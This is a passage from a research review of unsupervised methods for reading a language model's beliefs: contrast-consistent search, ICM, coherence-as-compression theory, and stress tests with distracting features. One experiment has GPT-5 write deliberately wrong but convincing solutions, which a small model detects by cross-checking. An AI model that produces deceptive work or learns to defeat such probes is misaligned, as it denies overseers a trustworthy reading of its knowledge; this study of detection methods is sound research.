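Random labels have no coherence, so coherence can't explain the performance they achieve. On Alpaca, prompting with random labels works almost as well as prompting with golden labels. On GSM8K, random labels reach at most about 61 percent, compared with about 68 percent for golden labels, so label quality can account for about seven points. Bootstrapping and consistency close most of the remaining gap, which leaves little for ICM's more computationally intensive search to add. In an edit to the comment about the probe, Roger wrote that the follow-up work had made him more skeptical that mutual predictability explains ICM's performance.

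This is stronger evidence against the search than against coherence. Consistency is one of the two terms in ICM's score. Bootstrapping never computes the other term, mutual predictability, but Shrivastava and colleagues note that labeling each item with the model's best guess given other labels often raises it anyway. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* treats the two methods as closely related because both look for labels that the model can compress well.

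Two comparisons also provide direct evidence that coherence matters apart from accuracy. Wen and colleagues replaced the golden labels with two equally accurate sets, one from ICM and one with errors scattered at random. When used as examples in a prompt, ICM's labels gave substantially better results on every benchmark. Mahbub and colleagues found the same on a set of international survey questions, where ICM's labels led to 71.7 percent accuracy and equally accurate but less coherent labels led to 67.0 percent. (They report an advantage of about eight points in their text, but these averages differ by just under five.) The result for Alpaca is puzzling because random labels did about as well as golden ones there in the later experiments. The faulty space in the prompt or the larger number of examples may be the reason.

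This is likely because ICM's mistakes follow a pattern. If the model has learned a common misconception, ICM will tend to mislabel every item that depends on it in the same way, so the labels still follow a clear rule. Random mistakes make the rule harder to recognize. On a benchmark where the model's own rule is mostly right, labels that follow that rule consistently are more useful than labels that follow the correct rule with random errors.

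The same property could limit the method. With enough training data, random mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes that follow a pattern do not, because each new batch of labels from the same model repeats them. This may partly explain why the unsupervised methods gained so little from 30,000 items. The search could also settle on a widely believed but false rule if that rule is easier for the model to predict than the truth. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore see no strong reason to expect these simple methods to draw out superhuman knowledge from very powerful models.

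## What theory says about coherence as a guide to truth

Burns and colleagues expected CCS to find truth because they thought few other features would take opposite values on a statement and its negation. This claim is partly mathematical, and Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems in December 2023 that count against it.

### Any feature can satisfy the CCS loss

According to the first theorem, every yes-or-no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, has a corresponding probe with the lowest possible CCS loss. For example, suppose the correct answers to four questions are 1, 0, 1, 0, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An irrelevant feature, whether the question is about an animal, has the values 1, 1, 0, 0. The corresponding probe outputs the feature's value for the "Yes" half of each pair and 1 minus that value for the "No" half.

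| Question | Correct answer | About an animal | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min(0, 1)² = 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe answers "Yes" to both questions about cats and "No" to both questions about Paris, so it is right half the time. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible, because the loss is a sum of squares. The calculation doesn't depend on what the feature means. The same construction gives zero loss for all 16 ways of answering four questions, and for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of answering a thousand.

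A real probe never reaches zero loss, because σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem shows that truth has no advantage among these imperfect probes either. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe that sorts them that way and has the same loss. It keeps the original outputs where the original answer already matches the desired sorting, and replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ where it doesn't.

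For example, suppose a fairly accurate probe answers "Are cats reptiles?" by giving 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", while the altered probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". Each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1, and its most confident value is 0.1 away from certainty, so both pairs have a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. This calculation uses the repaired confidence loss, as the proof does. With the original confidence loss, the totals would be 0.05 and 0.02, but only because that loss favours low probabilities, for unexplained reasons, and here that lowers the loss of the wrong answer.

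Adding more rules of logic would still leave many consistent sets of verdicts. A stricter objective could require the verdict on every "and" or "or" sentence built from the original statements to follow from the verdicts on its parts. This would eliminate many combinations of verdicts. But if the original statements are logically independent, as "Paris is in France" and "cats are mammals" are, any assignment of true and false to them extends consistently to all the compound sentences. With n such statements, 2ⁿ complete sets of verdicts obey every rule, because each describes a way the world could have been.

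### What a linear probe can express

The theorems show only that these probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express these functions, and that training may not find them even if a linear probe can express them. The probe CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and they see no robust argument that any of these will favour truth.

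Requiring the probe to be linear may exclude very little on the training questions. With 600 contrast pairs there are 1,200 activations to classify, and a probe with 4,096 weights can usually classify them in any pattern, although centring excludes a probe that answers "Yes" to every question. Memorized classifications don't help on new questions, which fits Roger's finding that the loss there was sometimes above 0.2. To keep the loss low on new questions, the probe's direction must systematically track some feature.

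A probe that detects only the irrelevant feature would have a high loss. Both halves of "Are cats mammals?" are about an animal, so a probe that detected animals would call both true. The probe needs to output 1 for an animal question ending in "Yes" or a non-animal question ending in "No", and 0 for the other two combinations. This kind of combination is called an exclusive or (XOR), because the output depends on whether the two features match or differ. If we plot the two features on perpendicular axes, the four combinations form the corners of a square. The texts that need a 1 are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the texts that need a 0. A linear probe can therefore use the irrelevant feature only if the model represents the combination along its own direction.

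Truth also depends on a combination of two pieces of information. A completed text such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true when its last word matches the correct answer, so CCS needs the model to have already combined the two. Doing so should help the model predict what comes next, because text that follows a right answer often differs from text that follows a wrong one. Computing whether a text asks about an animal and ends in "Yes" has no obvious use for prediction.

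### The dispute over irrelevant combinations

Researchers disputed whether models represent such combinations anyway, as Marks recounts in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024). In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues ended both halves of each pair with the same irrelevant word, and some CCS probes sorted the pairs by that word. Marks objected that such a probe would label both halves the same way and so have a high loss. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied that the probe had learned the exclusive or (XOR) of the irrelevant word and the answer word. Centring removes the direction for the answer word but leaves the direction for the combination.

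Marks found Shah's claim so implausible that he ran experiments to disprove it. He took statements about the locations of cities and their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. Tracking whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears in a statement has no evident use for a model, yet linear probes on Llama-2-13B could detect this with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. They still could after Marks centred the plain and negated statements separately, as CCS does with its two answer words, so he concluded that Shah was right.

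When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probes no longer beat 75 percent. A probe can reach that figure without any direction for the combination, by getting three of the four cases right. The model therefore seems to learn the combination during training, though it may not do so for every pair of features. One reader tried a different model, combining the name with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and got no higher than 75 percent.

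Shah and Marks discussed two kinds of explanation for why the model may compute many combinations of features. Some combinations may turn out to be useful, as one with "not" easily could, or the combinations may be by-products of other computations. In either case, Shah expected the combinations to be less salient than the features they combine, and Marks's data were consistent with this. The largest component of the activations separated plain from negated statements, and the third separated the two names, but the combination became visible only from about the sixth component onwards.

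This makes the theorems matter much less in practice, though they still matter. CCS tends to find directions along which activations vary widely, so if the model represents truth clearly, CCS will usually find truth rather than a faint combination of an irrelevant feature with the answer word. It may still fail when the irrelevant feature is so prominent that even this combination varies more than truth does.

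Marks's result also suggests a way for transfer to fail even when nothing in the training data is misleadingly correlated with truth. Suppose a probe is trained only on statements about geography. One direction in the model has the value 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Another, for the combination of truth and topic, has the same values on geography but the opposite values on everything else. The two directions match on the training data, so the probe uses both. A true statement about geography then scores 1 + 1 = 2. On other topics, true statements score 1 − 1 = 0 and false ones score −1 + 1 = 0, so the probe does no better than chance.

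If the combination varies only a quarter as much as truth, a probe that weights each direction by how much true and false statements differ along it does much better. A true statement then scores 1 + 1/16 on geography and 1 − 1/16 elsewhere. Marks found both outcomes to some extent. A probe trained on statements beginning "Alice:" worked well on those beginning "Bob:", but a probe trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones.

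### Can researchers list the candidates?

By December 2022, Burns had accepted that a model might contain several truth-like features, such as what is true and what people would say is true, but he argued that there would be few. A model might benefit from representing what a typical person believes about a question, but it would rarely benefit from representing what Bill Gates believes unless the prompt asked about him. Researchers could therefore find one truth-like direction, search for another uncorrelated with it, and repeat until they had found them all. They would then need only a little extra information to identify the model's own view.

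Choosing one of eight candidates takes three bits of information, or three well-chosen questions with known answers, whereas a supervised probe might need hundreds of labels. But the candidates must disagree on those questions. Distinguishing the model's own view from an informed person's requires questions that informed people get wrong or cannot answer, so even three known answers can be very hard to get.

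Farquhar and colleagues reject the premise that there are few candidates. To predict internet text, a model must predict what many famous individuals and people with different politics, cultures and superstitions would write, so features representing their beliefs would be useful. These features would also pass most consistency tests, since people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. A new consistency condition would exclude features for people with muddled beliefs, but not for someone well-informed and consistent. This argument is conceptual, and their experiments do not count such features in a model.

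Existing results do not settle the number, but they show two practical difficulties. The list of directions can be much longer than the list of distinct features, as with Roger's twenty perpendicular directions. Someone also has to identify which direction on the list represents truth, and Schouten and Bloem could do this for COPA only with correct labels.

### Coherence as compression

The theorems about CCS treat all consistent answers as equal. A pretrained language model does not, because it finds some sets of answers much more probable than others. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu and colleagues build a theory on this. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

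log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Here P(a₁) is the probability the model gives to the first answer, P(a₂ | a₁) is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The sum equals the logarithm of the probability of the whole set of answers. This assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of real language models.

The definition makes coherence a measure of compression. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable messages, so a set of answers with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Coherence is the negative of this description length, so the most coherent set of answers has the shortest description. Answers that follow a rule have short descriptions because the model can predict the rest from the first few.

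Truth often follows rules, but so do many errors. Suppose 40 percent of the writers in a model's training text believe a myth, for instance that the colour red enrages bulls, and answer every question about bulls and colours accordingly. The other 60 percent know better, but each of them slips on 15 percent of the questions, at random. If the model has learned these proportions, it gives the following probabilities to complete sets of answers:

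| Number of questions | All answers right | All answers follow the myth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The model would favour the right answer to each of the ten questions if asked them one at a time, but would get all ten wrong if asked for the most coherent set of answers. This is because believers in the myths always give the same ten answers, while informed writers give many slightly different sets, which makes each set less probable. The correct set takes 3.1 bits to describe, compared with 1.3 for the mythical set.

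If instead 40 percent of writers always know the truth and the rest make unsystematic errors, the same arithmetic shows that coherence corrects a model that gets every question wrong when it takes the questions one at a time. Coherence favours whichever answers are common and systematic, so it helps to the extent that truth is more systematic than error in the text the model learned from.

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that coherence might lead to a conspiracy theory or some other consistent falsehood. They answer that the pretrained model already contains a great deal of knowledge, so a theory that contradicts most of its training text starts with a low probability. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one best set of beliefs. Their answer is good for rare falsehoods, but it doesn't protect against errors that the training text repeats.

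### What the optimality theorem guarantees

The paper's main theorem, Theorem 5.5, concerns a learner that is given correct labels for N questions and has to answer others. The learner chooses the set of answers that maximizes accuracy on the labelled questions minus a penalty that grows with the set's description length. Description length depends on a prior, meaning an initial assignment of probabilities to sets of answers. The theorem gives a lower bound on the learner's accuracy and shows that this bound is highest when the prior is closest to the distribution that produced the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the best prior available, because it has learned from the largest sample of that distribution.

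A simpler result in the paper shows how the guarantee depends on labels and on the prior. Let L be the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers under the prior, and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Then

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

If the correct answers take 100 bits and δ is 1 percent, 1,000 labels guarantee an accuracy of 36 percent and 10,000 labels guarantee 80 percent. If the correct answers are less probable under the model and take 1,000 bits, 10,000 labels guarantee only 37 percent. The formula gives no guarantee without labels, which is the setting CCS and ICM were designed for.

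Theorem 5.5 requires even more labels, because it holds only if log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the average description length. For answers that take 100 bits, we might set log₂(1/δ) at 1,000. The largest penalty in the bound is √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N), and keeping it to ten percentage points would take 200,000 labels. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a method with the best worst-case bound can still perform worse than other methods on typical problems, and they have not compared theirs with any.

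The theorem's notion of accuracy raises a further problem. Accuracy here means agreement with answers drawn from the data-generating distribution, and the argument for pretrained models treats their training text as a sample from that distribution. When the text repeats a common error, repeating it counts as accurate if the distribution includes the error. If the distribution contains only the truth, the text is a biased sample of it, and the model may be a poor prior on the questions affected by the error.

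Methods without labels depend on a separate claim, Conjecture 5.9. Under this conjecture, optimizing coherence alone, with a prior that has already learned from labelled data, is equivalent to optimizing accuracy on those labels minus the penalty, provided the number of unlabelled questions is right. The argument relies on two approximations that Qiu and colleagues do not prove: that the total training loss is roughly proportional to accuracy times the number of examples, and that averages over questions stabilize as the number of questions grows.

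In theory, the method should fail when the unlabelled questions greatly outnumber the related material in the model's training, because coherence among the new answers can overwhelm what the model learned. If nothing in its training bears on the questions, as may be true of questions no human has been able to answer, the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large.

### The experiments on compression

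In the first of three preliminary experiments accompanying the theory, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote solutions to groups of about five related problems in advanced applied mathematics. Some solutions were honest attempts, and for others the prompt asked for incorrect but convincing work. A tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one separately. But when the researchers measured how much more probable the solutions in a group became when read together, the honest groups scored higher. This suggests that a weak model can detect deception by cross-checking answers, although it is unclear whether this method would work on a model that had learned to deceive, rather than one following instructions to do so.

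In the second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems and was shown some of its other answers each time. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. Accuracy also rose from about 30 to about 40 percent on new problems of the same type. Meta reports 44.4 percent for this model under different test conditions, so the procedure may mostly have recovered ability the model already had. An earlier version of the procedure sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of answers, and the researchers stabilized it by generating half of the new answers without showing the model the revised ones.

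The third experiment compared priors. For eight chatbots, the researchers calculated the correlation between the coherence of each chatbot's answers to research questions and its rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two responses. The correlation improved as the model used as the prior grew, most for base models, less for models trained to reason and least for ordinary chat models. This agrees with the theory, in which priors close to the training data are better. The result is weak evidence about truth because it covers only eight chatbots and the ratings measure what people like.

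### Which measure of coherence?

The score that detected the deceptive solutions was the group's coherence minus the sum of the solutions' separate log-probabilities. It measured only how much the solutions supported one another, and it differs from the score to maximize according to the theory.

Philosophers have debated the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, which Erik Olsson revised in 2025, rejects joint probability as a measure of coherence. Suppose one of five equally likely suspects committed a crime. If two witnesses both name John, the probability that both are right is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if one says "John or James" and the other says "John or Mary", but the first two reports agree more closely. Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing the joint probability by the product of the separate probabilities, which gives 5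 for the first pair and 1.25 for the second. The logarithm of this ratio is the score that worked in the deception experiment.

But a measure can capture agreement well and still be a poor guide to truth. Suppose 1 percent of writers accept a conspiracy theory and give its answer to three questions about it, while the other 99 percent reject that answer on all three.

| Score, in bits | Conspiracy theory | Accepted account |
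|---|---|---|
| Joint log-probability | −6.6 | −0.01 |
| ICM's mutual predictability | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of Shogenji's measure | 13.3 | 0.03 |

Joint probability is much higher for the accepted account, as Qiu and colleagues say it should be. Shogenji's measure is much higher for the conspiracy theory, because the theory's answers are rare separately but always occur together. ICM's mutual predictability, which measures how well each label can be predicted from all the others, is the same for both in this idealized case, because anyone who has seen two of the answers can predict the third with certainty. In practice, a model's general knowledge may still steer the ICM search towards the accepted account.

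Peter Klein and Ted Warfield pointed out in 1994 that adding a belief to a set can make the set more coherent but can never make it more likely that every belief in it is true. Suppose a detective believes that a suspect committed a murder and that an honest witness saw him 200 miles away at the time. Adding the belief that the suspect has an identical twin makes the detective's beliefs more coherent, but it also makes them less likely to all be true, because the suspect might not have a twin. Bovens and Hartmann, and later Olsson, proved more general results that cast doubt on whether any measure of coherence can reliably indicate truth.

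### Agreement between witnesses

Even so, agreement is often excellent evidence. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable, because they would be unlikely to invent the same falsehood. Laurence BonJour went further in 1985, claiming that independent agreement can have this effect even if no single report has any credibility of its own.

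Probability theory supports Lewis on this point, under the standard definition of independence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a witness says "true" 60 percent of the time when the claim is true and 40 percent of the time when it is false. One report of "true" multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and raises the probability of the claim from 50 to 60 percent. Ten independent reports of "true" multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the probability to 98 percent. If the witnesses are equally likely to say "true" whether the claim is true or false, each report multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 50 percent however many reports agree. Olsson's general result, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that combining independent but individually useless reports yields nothing useful.

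BonJour's position still has defenders. Some philosophers propose weaker definitions of independence or of individual credibility, under which agreement can create support where there was none. Ted Poston argues that the result depends on the probabilistic framework and need not apply to theories that define coherence by how well beliefs explain one another.

The witnesses' independence matters as much as their reliability. Suppose there is some chance that all ten are repeating a single source, which is as reliable as any one of them. The table shows the probability that the claim is true after all ten have asserted it.

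| Chance of a single source | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 100% | 60% |

Even a 1 percent chance that witnesses share a single source removes much of the benefit of their agreement. Ten mediocre witnesses would rarely all agree if they were independent, so when all ten do, a common source becomes a likely explanation.

Agreement is also stronger evidence of truth when there are more possible stories. Lewis compared false witnesses agreeing to repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a very large number. Suppose there are 100 equally likely stories, and each witness is right 20 percent of the time and otherwise picks a false story at random. Two matching reports then make a story 86 percent likely. On a yes-or-no question, two matching reports from witnesses who are right 60 percent of the time make an answer only 69 percent likely,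 because two wrong witnesses always give the same answer. CCS and most uses of ICM look for yes-or-no verdicts.

These results concern human witnesses, and applying them to a language model's answers is an inference. The reliability condition often holds, since models beat chance on many tasks before any search for coherence begins. This fits Shrivastava and colleagues' finding that bootstrapping improves on a model's first guesses when most of them are right. But on questions where a popular misconception makes the model wrong more often than right, the same mathematics implies that agreement is evidence of error. If ten independent answers, each with a 40 percent chance of being right, all supported a claim, it would be only 2 percent likely to be true.

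The independence condition almost certainly fails, because one set of weights produces all the answers and a single misconception in the training text can affect many of them. Using several models would only partly help, because they share much of their training text.

Coherence on the questions used in the search is also little evidence of truth, because the search optimizes for it. CCS adjusts its probe until it gives opposite answers to the two halves of each pair, and ICM revises labels until they predict one another. Coherence on questions outside the search is more informative because it shows that the probe or labels follow some systematic feature, though the theorems about CCS do not establish which one.

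Successful transfer to a second dataset is like agreement from a second witness, which adds little if both witnesses rely on the same source. If text probability or sentiment correlates with truth in both datasets, a direction that tracks either one could transfer, so the transfer is little evidence that the direction tracks truth.

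## Experiments that add a competing feature

Researchers add a second feature to the prompts to test whether a coherence objective finds truth or the added feature. They usually assign this feature at random, so that it carries no information about the correct answers. A probe that tracks truth should then be accurate on the correct labels and score about 50 percent on the added feature. A probe that tracks the added feature should do the reverse.

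### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues ran several such experiments in 2023 on Chinchilla, T5 and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. Their data were film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and encyclopedia topics. In each setting they fitted 50 CCS probes from different random starts and reported all of them, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

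The ordinary film prompt gave a review and ended with its supposed sentiment, "positive" or "negative". The modified version added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, with both prompts in a contrast pair getting the same word. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified the ordinary prompts well, but the extra words reduced their accuracy on sentiment to about 50 percent. PCA and k-means, which sorts points into clusters, separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead. Many of the CCS probes also separated them perfectly and others did not, although the probes differed only in their random initialization.

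In plots of the activations, the reviews grouped mainly by the added word and, less prominently, by sentiment. A probe trained with labels also remained accurate, but Farquhar and colleagues measured this on the probe's own training data, where thousands of weights can fit almost any pattern. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeating the experiment on Mistral-7B with other random words and a separate test set. On that test set, the labelled probe was 94 percent accurate on sentiment, while CCS averaged 53 percent and PCA 51, so the unsupervised methods missed information that was present in the activations.

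The methods did not always find the added word instead of the right answer. On encyclopedia topics, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the right answer than with Banana or Shed, so PCA and k-means did well, and CCS sometimes found one feature and sometimes the other. The added words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL on all the datasets, though some of its CCS probes still learned them.

### A stated opinion

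Ending half the texts with "Banana" is artificial, so Farquhar and colleagues next tried a more realistic distraction. They began the prompt by introducing Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and adding that everyone copies her answers. They followed this with the review, a randomly chosen opinion from Alice ("Alice thinks it is positive"), the question "What do you think?" and an answer beginning "I think it is".

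On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. This time the CCS probes agreed with one another, and the result was similar at every layer the researchers tried. The effect was clear after a single mention of her opinion for Chinchilla and T5, but only after several, such as "She says it's clearly positive", for T5-FLAN-XXL.

Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote against concluding that CCS found Alice's beliefs. Alice's "positive" or "negative" comes shortly before the answer's "positive" or "negative", so a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the two words match, without any representation of Alice. A version in which Alice "loved" or "hated" the film would help separate the two explanations, because her opinion would no longer use the same word as the answer.

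The wording also makes Alice's opinion a sensible guess. If everyone copies her, whoever says "I think it is" will probably copy her too, so a model trained to predict text should predict her answer there, whatever the review says. The experiment therefore shows that CCS can miss the review's sentiment, but it is a less clear example than the Banana and Shed experiment of a method finding an irrelevant feature.

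### An implied opinion

The next experiment removed the matching words. Farquhar and colleagues used encyclopedia texts with two possible topics each, and began every prompt with three examples of Alice choosing a topic. In the ordinary version, she always chose correctly. In the modified version, she gave wrong answers for texts about companies, with the explanation that she was an anti-capitalist and wanted to avoid the word. The prompt then presented a new text, and Alice answered "Choice 1" in one half of the contrast pair and "Choice 2" in the other.

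Half of the new texts were about companies. The researchers chose the sign of each probe using only the other half, so a probe that tracked Alice's answers should have near 100 percent accuracy on other topics and near 0 percent on companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla showed this pattern. The rest predicted the correct topic, as did PCA and k-means, although plots showed that the activations also separated the texts by Alice's answers.

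Which probes were wrong depends on what the final sentence means. It reports what Alice says, and after those examples, "Alice says 'Choice 2'" may well be true even when Choice 1 is the right topic. A probe that followed Alice could therefore be tracking whether that sentence is true, while a probe that ignored her could be tracking the topic of the text. CCS found both kinds of probe, and nothing in its objective favors either.

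The result also depends on the model. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate with both prompts, and those on T5 mostly learned to separate companies from everything else even when Alice answered correctly. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three smaller models. With Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate on companies and none scored near zero. But Mistral's own answers often followed Alice's, and its accuracy on company texts fell from 96 percent with the ordinary prompt to 39 percent with the modified one.

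CCS therefore worked on Mistral as its inventors had hoped, recovering the right answer when the model was giving the wrong one. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the result differed on Chinchilla because that model has ten times as many parameters and may represent Alice's opinion more clearly. If so, larger models would make the problem worse, but two models from different companies are not enough to establish a trend.

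### The wording of the question

Changing the prompt can alter the result even without adding a competing feature. Farquhar and colleagues fitted probes to TruthfulQA using three prompts. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt began with an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths, and the "professor" prompt attributed the same instruction to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did poorly with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially PCA and k-means. Differences between prompts were less systematic on the other two models, and accuracy on T5 was mostly at chance.

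They argue that a method that detects knowledge should not be sensitive to such details. That seems too strong, because the instructions could change what the model works out about an answer as well as what the probe finds. A labelled probe helps to distinguish these two effects. Laurito and colleagues ran the three prompts on Mistral-7B using CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims. They chose it over TruthfulQA because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and found their results on it too noisy to interpret. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

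| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The labelled probe detected the truth of the claims equally well with every prompt. The unsupervised methods found it more easily with some prompts than with others, presumably because the instructions in those prompts made truth stand out more. With the literal prompt, PCA came within two points of the labelled probe. A good prompt can therefore close most of the gap between unsupervised methods and the labelled probe, but a researcher without labels cannot tell which prompt is good.

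### Removing a rival by clustering

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove competing features like Banana and Shed before fitting the probe. Ordinary centring can't remove them. Suppose the model has a direction for the combination of the added word and the answer word. A text scores 3 along it if it pairs "positive" with Banana or "negative" with Shed, and −3 otherwise. Half of the "positive" texts end in Banana and half in Shed, so their average is 0, and subtracting it changes nothing. If truth moves a text by only 1 in either direction, the probe finds the combination instead of truth.

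Among the Banana texts alone, however, every "positive" text scores 3, so subtracting their average reduces them all to 0. Truth survives, because about half the reviews in that group are favourable. The method, cluster normalisation, therefore has two steps before the usual fitting of a probe:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair and sort these averages into clusters with a standard algorithm, which also chooses the number of clusters.
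2. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the activations, separately for each answer word.

Averaging the two halves of each pair is meant to prevent the clustering from separating examples by truth. One half is true and the other false, so that difference should cancel, while a word that appears in both halves remains.

The table shows average accuracy on sentiment for Mistral-7B, in percent. Laurito and colleagues used the clusters only in training and centred the test set in the usual way.

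| Added feature | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The repair recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. Across six models it usually helped, and it helped more with random words than with the Alice prompts. With Phi-2, it made the probes worse on the Alice prompts. It made no difference on the three CommonClaim prompts, which had no separate feature to remove. Laurito and colleagues say that it doesn't address the harder problem of distinguishing a model's own knowledge from knowledge it is simulating.

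The method could also remove information about truth. Both halves of a pair contain the same film review, so their average may reflect whether the review is favourable. If the algorithm clustered the texts by favourability, every "positive" text in the favourable cluster would be true, and centring would erase the difference between true and false. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the averages containing no such information. They write that this condition seems to hold in practice, and their gains on film reviews suggest that the method did not fail badly there.

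Canavan and colleagues retested cluster normalisation in 2026 on school mathematics problems where the prompt mentioned a professor's opinion, and it did not noticeably improve either CCS or PCA. This may be because the earlier prompts fell into two groups, those ending in "Banana" and those ending in "Shed", whereas the professor in the mathematics prompts names a different number each time. The competing feature there is whether that number agrees with the first or the second solution, which an algorithm that groups similar texts may never find. Neither study tested this explanation, and the retest covered only one of the new datasets.

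### Rivals in mathematics problems

The retest was part of a broader set of stress tests that Canavan and colleagues published in February 2026. They compared CCS and PCA with prompting methods, including bootstrapped prompting, which they used in place of ICM. They also compared them with a probe trained on labels from an easy task, judging statements of the form "x is larger than y". Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

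Their mathematics data came from GSM8K. Each prompt gave a problem with two solutions, one right and one wrong, and claimed that Response 1 was more correct than Response 2. They then added one of three features to a solution chosen at random:

| Added feature | Drop in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's answer agrees with the solution | More than 10 points |
| The solution has extra or altered punctuation | Within 5 points |
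| The solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that agreement with the professor is the most salient of these features and tense the least. This is plausible, but they inferred the order from the results and did not measure salience separately. They could have measured how much the activations vary with each feature and checked whether that predicts the drop.

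The professor also differs from the other two features because a professor's opinion on a mathematics problem is normally evidence about the answer. The remark was right only half the time in this dataset, but a single prompt doesn't reveal that, and a small model that is uncertain about the solution may reasonably give the remark some weight. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a change in the model's own judgement rather than a failure to detect that judgement. The same applies to Alice the expert, but not to Banana, Shed, punctuation or tense.

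### Asking for one thing and getting another

Two other datasets needed no added feature because their texts already had two sets of labels. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled independently for factual correctness and political leaning. Canavan and colleagues used two prompts for each statement, one claiming that it was left-wing and the other that it was factually correct.

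This is a good test of whether a method tracks truth, because the truth of the claim depends on the prompt. For a false left-wing statement, "this is left-wing" is true and "this is factually correct" is false. A truth probe should give different outputs for these two claims, while a probe for political leaning would give the same output for both.

Every method's answers matched the labels for political leaning better than the labels for correctness when the prompt asked about leaning. This was still true when the prompt asked about correctness, except for combinations of many PCA directions. A language model with 8 billion parameters may lack the information needed to classify many of these statements as correct or incorrect. That would explain low accuracy on correctness, but not, by itself, why the answers matched political leaning.

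The other dataset, Civil Comments, consists of reader comments from news sites. When the task was to decide whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Bootstrapping states the question in words in every prompt, which may have helped, but it did the same on LIAR and its answers still tracked political leaning there.

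The probe trained on number comparisons failed on both datasets too. Its training data contained no politics and no insults, so it can't have learned the competing features there. Fitting a probe on data without a competing feature is therefore not enough to ensure that it transfers to data with one. The direction it found may have contained a component that varies with politics but made no difference on statements about numbers. Or the model may represent left-wing statements as more likely to be true, in which case the probe correctly read a biased model.

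### Training sets with only one kind of answer

A training set for catching rare misbehaviour will be almost entirely good behaviour, with no labels to balance it. In principle this should make CCS fail, because centring removes part of the truth signal when the classes are unbalanced, and all of the average difference between true and false when every claim is of one kind.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set from 0 to 100 percent and tested how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. As expected, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when trained on only correct solutions than on a balanced set. When trained on only incorrect solutions, they did at least as well as on the balanced set.

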